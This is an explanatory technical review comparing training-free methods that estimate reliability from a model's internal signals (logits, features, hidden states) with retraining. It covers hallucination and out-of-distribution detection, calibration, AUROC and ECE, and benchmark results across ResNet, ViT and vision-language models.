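# Reliability from a model's internal signals: training-free methods compared with retraining

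## Internal signals, reliability, and what counts as training-free

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, after which they normally stay fixed. The network then computes an answer to each new input in a series of steps. Users see only the answer, but whoever runs the model can also record the intermediate results, called internal signals. These often differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers use the difference to estimate how far to trust an answer, and sometimes to change it, without changing the weights. The main alternative is to train the model further.

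The interest comes largely from uses where a confident mistake does harm. In *Towards Reliable Deep Foundation Models*, a doctoral thesis from Chalmers, Liu (2025) describes a plant-identification app. If a species was absent from its training data, the app should send the photograph to a botanist instead of recommending a treatment. In *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, a thesis from Bologna written partly with satellites in mind, Manovi (2026) asks whether activations, the numbers a network's layers output, could serve as a model's vital signs.

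### From input to answer

Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes: cat, fox and teapot. The photograph enters as a list of pixel values. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset and applies a nonlinear function. The list that comes out is that layer's hidden state. The last hidden state before the output, which the literature calls the penultimate-layer feature, goes by the letter $z$. From $z$ the final layer computes one number per class, the logit. For class $c$ the logit is $f_c = w_c^{\top}z + b_c$, where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and offset for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

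$$p_c = \frac{\exp(f_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, fox and teapot give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier's answer is "cat".

That last step loses some information. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three probabilities, and the probabilities sum to one even when the photograph shows a bicycle. Many detectors therefore use the logits or $z$ instead. Liu's thesis sorts published scores by whether they use features, logits or probabilities.

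A language model adds attention and repetition. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a vector. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Within a block, an attention step mixes information between positions and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. For the attention step the model multiplies its matrix of token vectors by three learned matrices to obtain queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

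$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax part is a table of attention weights. Its row for the question mark holds one weight for every token up to that point, and the weights sum to one. A large weight on "Australia" means that the vector at that position contributes heavily to the update. Each block holds several such tables, because several attention "heads" run in parallel.

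After the last block, a linear layer called the language head maps the hidden state at the final position to one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the chosen token to its input and runs again. A twenty-token answer therefore produces twenty sets of hidden states, attention weights and logits, which a detector must combine, for example by averaging.

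Token probabilities also reflect both uncertainty about facts and the different ways to word an answer. "Canberra" and "The" are both good first tokens for the answer, so a probability of 0.5 for either doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about the fact. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, work the same way, except that an image encoder supplies extra vectors for the picture.

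### Four reliability tasks

Researchers put these signals to four uses, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

Error detection gives each answer a risk score, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For language models this is usually called hallucination detection, but "hallucination" can refer to different failures. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, count any incorrect response as a hallucination. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, asks whether a prompt and its answer come from the distribution of truthful pairs. For the vision-language models in Liu's thesis, a hallucination is a response that the image does not support. A correct guess about an object outside the frame would be a hallucination by this definition but not by the first.

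Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the model's answer is right. A classifier for cats, foxes and teapots has no right answer for a bicycle, so the useful response is to flag the picture. The classifier can also misclassify an ordinary cat. Liu's thesis cites earlier work in which existing OOD scores detected such misclassified familiar images less well than unfamiliar ones.

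Calibration is about the confidence attached to a prediction. Liu imagines a medical model that reports a disease with 98% confidence when the real likelihood is 60%, which could lead to needless treatment. If the model reported 59%, a doctor would order more tests. The simplest repair, temperature scaling, changes $T$ in the softmax formula. With $T=2$, the cat, fox and teapot probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

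The remaining task is to change the answer. Liu's thesis contains one such method. At each step, the decoder picks the hidden state with the lowest energy (a quantity computed from the logits) from all the layers and predicts the next token from it. Another approach adds a steering vector, a fixed direction, to the hidden states during generation. These interventions can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, whereas methods that only read signals leave the answer unchanged.

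### Measuring ranking and calibration

The standard measure for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases flagged as the flagging threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random bad case has a higher risk score than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

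Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

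AUROC depends only on order. Calibration needs a different measure, and the common one is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

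If confidence is one minus the risk score, the same five answers can be split into two bins at 0.5. The lower bin holds confidences of 0.1 (wrong) and 0.4 (right), with average confidence 0.25 and accuracy 0.5. The upper bin holds 0.6 (wrong), 0.7 and 0.8 (both right), with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.67. The ECE is 0.12. Halving every risk score preserves the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the ECE rises to 0.16.

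ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the original five answers give 0.08 instead of 0.12. Liu's thesis notes that ECE is a biased estimate for reasons like this. Published values are comparable only when they use the same binning.

AUROC varies widely with the choice of signal. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tested three vision-language models on the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Measures of where the model's attention fell in the image predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The entropy of the output distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty, did about as badly. Small classifiers fitted to hidden states reached 0.738 on PaliGemma, 0.956 on LLaVA and 0.971 on Qwen2-VL.

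These gaps are large, but they come from one benchmark. A companion study, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), ran the same three models on four benchmarks and compared the hidden-state classifiers with the models' own output confidence. The classifiers did better in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all four with LLaVA but only three of the eight with the other two models. Hidden states can carry a strong signal where the output carries almost none, but this does not hold in general.

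### Scores, probes and retraining

What separates the methods is how much somebody has to fit, and to what.

A label-free score is a fixed formula applied to internal signals. The simplest is one minus the highest softmax probability; others use the largest logit or the entropy of the whole distribution. Computing such a score requires no answers marked right or wrong. Labelled cases are still needed to measure its AUROC and, in practice, to choose a sensible threshold.

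Fitting a probe takes more work. An engineer collects questions, has the model answer them, marks the answers, records the hidden states and fits a small classifier to predict the marks from those states. The model's weights don't change. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion* (2026) describes probes as state of the art and needing little compute to run, but dependent on training data and limited in how well they generalise. The paper proposes a competing method, so its criticism of probes may not be impartial.

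Retraining changes the model's own behaviour. Du's thesis, which develops methods of this kind for image models, writes the general aim as

$$\min\,\bigl[R_{\text{accuracy}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{reliability}}\bigr]$$

The first term penalises errors on familiar inputs, the second can penalise failures to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Taken literally, the second term requires people to label large numbers of inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. Du avoids this by generating artificial outliers during training. Retraining may change any answer, including those that were right before, so accuracy must be measured again.

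The term "training-free" only partly matches these categories. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) give a strict definition in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, under which a method is training-free if it involves no gradient-based optimisation of the model or of any auxiliary component. A gradient measures how the error would change with a small change to each weight, and training uses it to decide how to adjust the weights.

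Prompting, token-selection rules, and steering vectors computed by contrasting activations on different prompts all count as training-free. LoRA does not, however little compute it uses, because it trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. A direct edit to the weights counts if it uses no gradients, so a method can be training-free in this sense without leaving the model frozen.

Other researchers use similar terms more loosely, for any method that leaves the main model unchanged. *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes small modules that read a language model's internal states and flag doubtful claims. It calls them "plug-and-play" because they do not affect generation, but the modules are trained, so they are not training-free in the strict sense. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, a post on a researcher's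 blog, ffabffrasca describes a similar case, a detector called ACT-ViT. It reads activations with a large, frozen pretrained network, but needs a newly trained linear adapter for each new language model.

Class averages are the awkward boundary case. The Mahalanobis score, a well-known OOD detector, takes the average feature $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how features spread around their averages. A new image gets the score

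$$\max_c\,-(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

which is low when the image's feature lies far from every class average. Computing the averages requires labelled training images but no gradients, so the method is training-free in the sense of Si and colleagues without being label-free. HaloScope, a hallucination detector in Du's thesis, is the reverse: it trains a truthfulness classifier, but on generated text that nobody has labelled.

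| Method | Labelled examples | Gradients | Main model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | No | No | Unchanged |
| Distance to class averages | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| HaloScope classifier | No | Yes | Unchanged |
| Probe fitted to marked answers | Yes | Usually | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | Usually | Yes | Changed |

Temperature scaling, which fits one number to labelled data, is hard to classify as training-free or not. Finding the number by gradient descent counts as training, while trying fifty values and keeping the best does not, although both may produce the same classifier. In practice, it seems more useful to know which labels and computations a method needs than whether it counts as training-free.

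### What the approach promises and what it requires

Manovi argues that indicators built only from forward activations and the network's own weights need little computation compared with methods that perturb the input, sample repeatedly or train auxiliary models, which matters on a satellite with a fixed energy budget. In the tests on vision-language models, checking whether ten sampled answers agreed took ten times as much computation as producing a single answer, while a probe uses states the model has already computed. Manovi's method does require setup, though. It projects activations onto directions taken from the weight matrices, and an offline stage must group those projections into clusters before monitoring can start.

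Methods that only read a model's internal signals are nearly guaranteed to leave its accuracy unchanged, as is temperature scaling. Methods that intervene on the internals are not, and Si and colleagues report that they often reduce the model's general usefulness.

Claims that these methods work on any model deserve more caution. Liu's thesis calls methods that revise token probabilities during decoding "training-free and compatible with different architectures". *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) claims better reliability without retraining, supported by tests on 17 datasets, four architectures and two vision-language models. Manovi more cautiously treats architecture-independence as a research question. Compatibility normally means that the same procedure can be applied to a new model, which is a weaker claim than that a detector fitted on one model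 works on another. Even the same procedure can give uneven results across models, such as 0.738 on PaliGemma and 0.971 on the best of the three models.

Using internal signals requires access to them. Si and colleagues count accessibility among the advantages of training-free methods, but their example is prompting, which works through any chat interface. They classify methods that use hidden states or change the weights as applicable only to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can monitor the internals of its own closed model, but its customers generally cannot. Ynetnews' *Can AI catch itself lying?* reports that a group at the Technion works around this with a detector that uses only output probabilities. The detector helps where a provider releases those probabilities, but it does not use hidden states or attention weights.

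### From unfamiliar images to hallucinated text

Much of the work on hallucination grew out of OOD detection, and the same researchers often worked on both. Liu's thesis starts with an entropy score for image classifiers, then presents a method for models that match images with text, and ends with the decoding method for hallucinated objects. Du's starts with artificial outliers for object detectors and ends with HaloScope. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a single method, EigenTrack, for both problems, with the aim of diagnosing failures in real time.

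The two are linked because a language model can be read as a classifier that chooses one token from its vocabulary at every step. When a classifier gets an input from a class it wasn't trained on, it still has to pick one of its existing classes, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as the classifier's own kind of hallucination. A score that identifies doubtful classifications might therefore also identify doubtful tokens, and its average over an answer might identify doubtful answers.

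The same paper explains why OOD scores are hard to apply to language models. Many of the scores need statistics from the training data, such as the average feature, but a language model's training data is often proprietary and in any case too large to process. Vocabularies run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with at most a few thousand classes for image classifiers, and most tokens are irrelevant at any given step, so the scores are noisier and require more computation. Random sampling also complicates scoring, because the token that appears may not be the one the model rated highest.

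Liu and colleagues adapted two OOD scores to address these difficulties and tested them on multiple-choice commonsense questions with a small Llama model. The adapted scores reached AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.69, against 0.63 for perplexity, a baseline computed from the probabilities of the generated tokens. The idea therefore carries over to language models, but the gain in this test was modest. The analogy also probably has limits, because a language model can answer an unusual question correctly and repeat a common misconception with high confidence. A measure of unfamiliarity would wrongly rate the misconception as more reliable than the correct answer.

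## Detecting unfamiliar images with a frozen classifier

Researchers developed most OOD scores on image classifiers and have tested them most thoroughly there. A typical test uses a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers run the classifier on ImageNet test pictures and on pictures from other collections, compute a score for each picture, and measure how well the score separates the two groups.

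Benchmarks sort the other collections by difficulty into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD pictures resemble the training classes, as an unseen species of bird resembles the birds in ImageNet. Far-OOD pictures, such as close-ups of textures, differ more. For ImageNet, the boundary is partly a convention. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ImageNet's classes are too varied for a clean division by content, so the benchmark divides the collections by how hard they are to detect.

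### Four kinds of score

The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c\,p_c$$

An engineer runs the picture through the classifier, applies softmax and flags the picture if the largest probability is low. (Choosing the cutoff is a separate problem.) The score needs nothing from the training data. Its weakness is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps that level by working on the logits directly:

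$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_c\exp(f_c/T)$$

Researchers call the negative of this quantity the energy, so familiar pictures should have low energy and a high score. Suppose one picture gives the logits 10, 9 and 0 and another gives 2, 1 and −8. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the largest softmax probability is 0.73 for both. But with $T=1$, the log-sum-exp is 10.3 for the first and 2.3 for the second. If familiar pictures usually score around 10, the second one looks unfamiliar. Both scores need only logits, so they were easy to try on language models later.

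The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. In practice, the energy score and the largest logit perform almost identically. Their AUROCs differ by 0.003 on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the field's default test model.

Both depend on familiar pictures having a high log-sum-exp, which ordinary training does not control directly. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, uses only the softmax probabilities, so it does not require a high log-sum-exp. Many networks do give familiar pictures a high log-sum-exp, but this is a by-product of training, and another network may not.

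Distance scores use the penultimate-layer feature $z$ instead of the logits. The Mahalanobis score, with its class averages and single covariance matrix, works best when the features of each class form a cloud of roughly the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\bigl\|\hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\bigr\|,\qquad \hat z=\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

Here $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest feature in a stored collection of training features, all scaled to length 1. The method needs no class labels, but it must search the whole collection at run time. For ImageNet, that is 1.28 million vectors, as *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) points out. A ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 entries, so at four bytes per entry the collection takes about 10 gigabytes.

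Activation shaping changes a copy of the feature before computing an energy score from it. The simplest version, ReAct, caps every entry:

$$\bar z_i=\min(z_i,\,c)$$

The cap $c$ is a high percentile of the activations that training pictures produce. The final layer turns the capped feature into logits, and the engineer computes their log-sum-exp. Capping can help when an unfamiliar picture activates a single entry strongly. For example, suppose a feature has three entries and a class's logit is their sum. A familiar picture with the feature (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) has a logit of 2.4. An unfamiliar picture with the feature (0.2, 3.0, 0.1) has a logit of 3.3, so it looks more familiar than the first. With a cap of 1, the first logit stays at 2.4 and the second falls to 1.3.

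ASH, a related method, sets the smaller entries of the feature vector to zero and enlarges the rest. SCALE keeps every entry and multiplies them all by one factor, computed from the largest entries' share of the total activation. In each case the engineer can still take the predicted class from the original feature vector, so accuracy need not change.

| Score | Signal it uses | What it needs from the training data |
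|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probabilities | Nothing |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | Feature $z$ | Labelled pictures, for class averages and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | Feature $z$ | The features of all training pictures, kept in storage |
| ReAct | Feature $z$ and final layer | A percentile of the activations |
| ASH, SCALE | Feature $z$ and final layer | Nothing, once the percentile is chosen |

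Several of these scores also require choosing a setting, such as $k$ or the percentile, which the table leaves out. Standard practice is to choose it on a validation set that contains both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, so published results for "frozen" scores often rely somewhat on OOD examples, though far less than retraining does.

### Retraining for the same purpose

The most direct alternative is to train the classifier on outliers. In outlier exposure, the engineer collects pictures that belong to none of the classes and adds a term to the loss:

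$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p_y\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\log p_c\Bigr]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for the correct class $y$. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier the same probability for each of the $C$ classes, so a classifier for cats, foxes and teapots would learn to assign each class a probability of about 0.33 when shown a bicycle. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, as $\alpha$ does in Du's general formula. After this training, even the maximum softmax probability can be a good detector, at least for outliers like those in the collection.

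*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that no collection of outliers covers everything a deployed classifier will encounter, and that near-OOD images are the hardest to cover. It adds that trying to accommodate many kinds of outliers can lower accuracy on the familiar classes.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), one of the methods in Du's thesis, does not need a collection of real outliers. During training, it models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, samples artificial outliers from the distribution's low-density edges, and trains the network to separate them from real features by their energy. Other methods change the loss and use no outliers. LogitNorm, for example, divides the logits by the length of the logit vector during training, so that the network cannot lower its loss just by making all its logits larger.

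BootOOD, the method of Wang and colleagues, also makes its own outliers, but places them between classes. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training: the features of each class gather tightly around the class average, and the averages sit at equal distances from a common centre and at equal angles to one another. For $C$ classes the cosine of that angle is $-1/(C-1)$. A point halfway between two class averages then lies closer to the centre than either of them. If the averages are at distance $r$, the halfway point is at

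$$r\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{C-1}\Bigr)}$$

or about $0.70\,r$ for 100 classes.

The network first trains normally until it approaches this state. The method then estimates the centre of the familiar features and their typical distance from it. In the second phase, it mixes pairs of features from different classes to make artificial outliers. An added radius head learns to assign these outliers distances well below the typical one, and a further penalty discourages them from pointing in the same direction as any class's weights. The ordinary classification loss applies throughout.

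At test time, the engineer discards the radius head and uses a standard score, such as the maximum softmax probability or the length of the feature vector. BootOOD therefore uses the same kinds of score as the frozen methods, but computes them from features that its training has reshaped. Whether this helps with near-OOD images depends on whether those images fall between the classes, an assumption Wang and colleagues take from earlier work.

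### What the benchmarks found

OpenOOD v1.5, which Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, was the reference comparison for some years. It ran the same tests on many detectors, using the same networks. Its results for frozen classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has not overturned the pattern they established.

Park and colleagues reprint those results as averages over all test collections, which for ImageNet-1K means two near-OOD and three far-OOD collections. Gursoy and Mansard evaluate many of the same scores in the OpenOOD framework, but average within each group before combining the two. If both used the same ResNet-50, as the figures suggest, the two kinds of average are enough to work out the near and far values separately:

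| Score on ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.77 | 0.94 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the feature lies from the directions in which training features mostly vary. All four newer scores clearly beat the baseline on far-OOD pictures. On near-OOD pictures, ReAct gains about 0.01, energy gains nothing, and the two scores that use distances in feature space are worse than taking the largest probability. Most published tables give only a single average over both groups, which hides this difference.

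The ranking of the methods also depends on the training set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the nearest-neighbour score had the best average AUROC of 13 frozen methods, at 0.922, and ASH had the worst, at 0.774. On ImageNet-1K, ASH came first with 0.887, and the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.826, only slightly ahead of the baseline's 0.816. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.879 on CIFAR-10 to 0.667 on ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR-10 tests used a smaller network, ResNet-18, which may explain part of the difference.

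Park and colleagues propose a newer score called FOLD, which measures how sharply the log-sum-exp curves as the feature changes. Their expression is the trace of a matrix of second derivatives. For a linear final layer it works out to

$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x)=\sum_c p_c\|w_c\|^2-\Bigl\|\sum_c p_c w_c\Bigr\|^2$$

FOLD measures the spread of the class weight vectors $w_c$, with each class weighted by its probability. The spread is zero if one class has all the probability and large if several classes with very different weights share it, so a large spread indicates an unfamiliar picture. Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the feature by its length raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because a long feature can push one probability close to 1 and so bring the spread close to zero whatever the picture shows.

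The best value of $\alpha$ was close to 1 for CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 for ImageNet. The wrong choice can make detection much worse. On ImageNet-200, a version with 200 classes, scaling every feature to the same length cut the AUROC of the energy score from 0.875 to 0.649. Feature length seems to be mostly noise on CIFAR-10, but it contains much of the signal on ImageNet.

When $\alpha$ was set by manual search for each dataset, FOLD combined with ReAct averaged an AUROC of 0.879 over four benchmarks, against 0.863 for ReAct alone. But on ImageNet-1K, neither FOLD nor its combinations beat the older ASH. Park and colleagues also tested AutoFOLD, which chooses $\alpha$ without any OOD images. It deletes the correct class's logit from familiar examples to imitate unfamiliar ones, then picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the two. AutoFOLD averaged 0.862, about the same as the nearest-neighbour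 score, so most of FOLD's advantage depended on tuning. However, the older scores also had their settings tuned on OOD examples, and AutoFOLD matched them without using any.

How these methods compare with retraining is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat earlier frozen-classifier scores and outlier-free training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with its clearest gains on near-OOD images. It was competitive with the best outlier-exposure methods and kept or improved ordinary accuracy. These are the developers' own results, and the largest of the three datasets has only a fifth of ImageNet-1K's classes. The 2026 papers on FOLD and TriScore compare their methods only with other frozen-classifier methods. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that training with outliers is highly effective where retraining is allowed, so FOLD's or TriScore's lead in its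 own comparisons is little evidence of whether frozen-classifier methods or retraining detects more unfamiliar images.

Retraining seems most promising for near-OOD images, where scores from a frozen classifier have barely improved on the baseline. It requires a new training run and rechecking the model's accuracy, and outlier exposure also requires a suitable set of outliers.

### The same score on another architecture

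Every classifier has logits and nearly all have a penultimate layer, so an engineer can compute these scores on almost any network, but their quality varies widely. Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 existing scores on four ImageNet networks. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. The AUROCs below are averages of the near-OOD and far-OOD results:

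| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.806 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.806 | 0.903 | 0.825 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| ReAct | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.775 | 0.819 |
| SCALE | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.670 | 0.707 |

SCALE is the best of these on ResNet-50 and the worst on both transformers. Energy beats the baseline on the two convolutional networks and falls well below it on both transformers. The difference is larger in practice than in AUROC. FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures that a detector wrongly flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Energy's FPR95 was 38% on RegNet and 89% on ViT-B/16, which makes it nearly useless on ViT-B/16 at that threshold. Some scores outside the table did even worse. ASH had an AUROC of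 0.524 on ViT-B/16, and DICE, which ignores part of the final layer's weights, had 0.545 on Swin-T.

The failures also occur on convolutional networks. Park and colleagues ran a similar test on RegNet and three other convolutional networks. ReAct and ASH both did worse than the baseline on RegNet, as ReAct did in the other study. ASH's AUROC ranged from 0.782 on RegNet to 0.889 on ResNeXt, and the nearest-neighbour score's from 0.729 on DenseNet to 0.917 on RegNet. FOLD varied less between networks and averaged 0.870, against 0.863 for the best older score. But adding ReAct, which can help on other convolutional networks, reduced FOLD's AUROC on RegNet from 0.938 to 0.894.

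CADRef, which compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, had the highest average score (0.871) across the four networks in Gursoy and Mansard's study. GEN, an entropy-like score that uses only the softmax probabilities and needs no training features, averaged 0.862. Gursoy and Mansard's own method, TriScore, averaged 0.827, behind seven of the older scores.

Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore mainly for pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier err, rather than for unfamiliar pictures. It combines an energy score with two other signals: how small a change in the feature would overturn the prediction, and how much the probabilities move when the picture is flipped or cropped. Estimating the first of these two requires gradients, but only to measure sensitivity, so nothing is trained. Each signal gets more weight when it is unusually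 high compared with its values on familiar pictures.

TriScore had the highest average AUROC across ten kinds of attack on all four networks, but the values were only 0.62 to 0.72. Nearest neighbour, ViM and CADRef each lost 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average when the test moved from ordinary unfamiliar pictures to attacked ones. An attacker who knows about TriScore can still evade it. TriScore also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes for each picture, while the energy score needs one forward pass.

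### The same architecture with another training recipe

A RegNet and a ViT differ in both structure and training, so the tables cannot show which difference matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates the effect of training by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. All were trained on ImageNet alone, and none was optimised for OOD detection. Some were trained on altered or mixed pictures, some on pictures with adversarial changes, some with contrastive methods that compare pictures with each other, and some with modern recipes that combine many improvements.

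The study tested 21 frozen-classifier scores on each network, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. These included the usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets, as well as handwritten digits, images of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

In this study, more accurate classifiers were a better basis for detection only up to a point, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.38 among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50, which gets 76.2% of ImageNet test pictures right, and −0.08 among more accurate networks. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, got 80.9% right but had an average AUROC of only 0.743 over all scores and test sets.

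Higher accuracy does not always come at this price. A network trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of the same picture, reached 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.897. The decline mostly involves particular recipes. Krumpl and colleagues looked closely at three of them. MixUp trains on blends of two pictures with blended labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one picture onto another, and TorchVision 2 uses both along with further regularisation. The figures are FPR95, so lower is better, for nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, a far-OOD set:

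| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

On the original network, ReAct wrongly flags about half as many familiar pictures as the largest logit does. On the TorchVision 2 network, which has the same architecture and training pictures, ReAct wrongly flags more than the largest logit does, so the capping that helped on the original network does harm here. The study chose ReAct's percentile afresh for every network, so an outdated setting doesn't explain the failure.

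The reason is that the recipes change the features. In the original network, average activation is nearly constant across entries for familiar pictures, while unfamiliar ones produce lower but more erratic activations. ReAct removes the erratic peaks. Stronger recipes make the features smaller and less variable, with more entries close to zero. In the TorchVision 2 network, the share of near-zero entries is more than a hundred times as high as in the original.

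The three-entry example from earlier shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose that in the new network a familiar picture has the feature (2.4, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (0.9, 0.8, 0). Without capping, the sums are 2.4 and 1.7, so the familiar picture correctly scores higher. With a cap of 1, the sums become 1.0 and 1.7, and the unfamiliar picture looks more familiar. ReAct works when the highest activations are mostly noise, but if training concentrates the evidence for a class in a few strong entries, capping removes that evidence.

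The largest logit and the energy score fail for a related reason. Under the stronger recipes, the largest logits of familiar pictures fall into a narrower range, which overlaps more with the range for unfamiliar pictures. Scores based on distances or on statistical patterns in the features were less affected. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations at many depths of the network with those typical of training pictures, was among the steadiest. Its result was on average 0.017 lower than on the original network.

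The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and score for 21%, the choice of network alone for 10%, and the choice of score alone for 7%. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every score performs poorly, raised the pairing's share to about a third. A ranking of scores on one network is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another, and for years most such rankings came from the original ResNet-50.

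The specialised scores can still be a good choice. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, ahead of GRAM at 6.5, though its results varied more, from excellent to mediocre. Krumpl and colleagues consider the top methods on established benchmarks generally reliable for a network trained in the original way. For heavily regularised networks, they recommend nearest neighbour, GRAM or a relative version of the Mahalanobis score, or testing the methods on the network in question. Testing seems the safest option, but it requires a sample of the unfamiliar pictures one expects to meet.

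A smaller check on four ViT-B/16 networks gave similar results. Scores that use distances or statistical patterns still performed well, while activation shaping did much worse. The check is too small to show how training recipe and architecture interact, but it suggests that developers unintentionally tuned many of these scores to one kind of convolutional network.

### Unfamiliar pictures and misclassified ones

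The same study also measured how well the scores separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong, which often have low confidence too. The maximum softmax probability separates these poorly. Its AUROC for telling unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet pictures was 0.907 when the classifier had labelled the ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.677 when it had mislabelled them. GRAM scored 0.897 in both cases, while nearest neighbour dropped from 0.891 to 0.840.

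The order reversed when the scores were used to tell correct predictions from errors on familiar pictures. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.848, nearest neighbour 0.632 and GRAM 0.500, so a good detector of unfamiliar pictures can be no better than chance at detecting errors. The better choice depends on the use. If a person will review every doubtful picture, it hardly matters why a picture is doubtful, and the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, covers both unfamiliar pictures and errors. But when the aim is to find new species, a score that also flags badly lit photographs of common ones will waste the reviewer's time.

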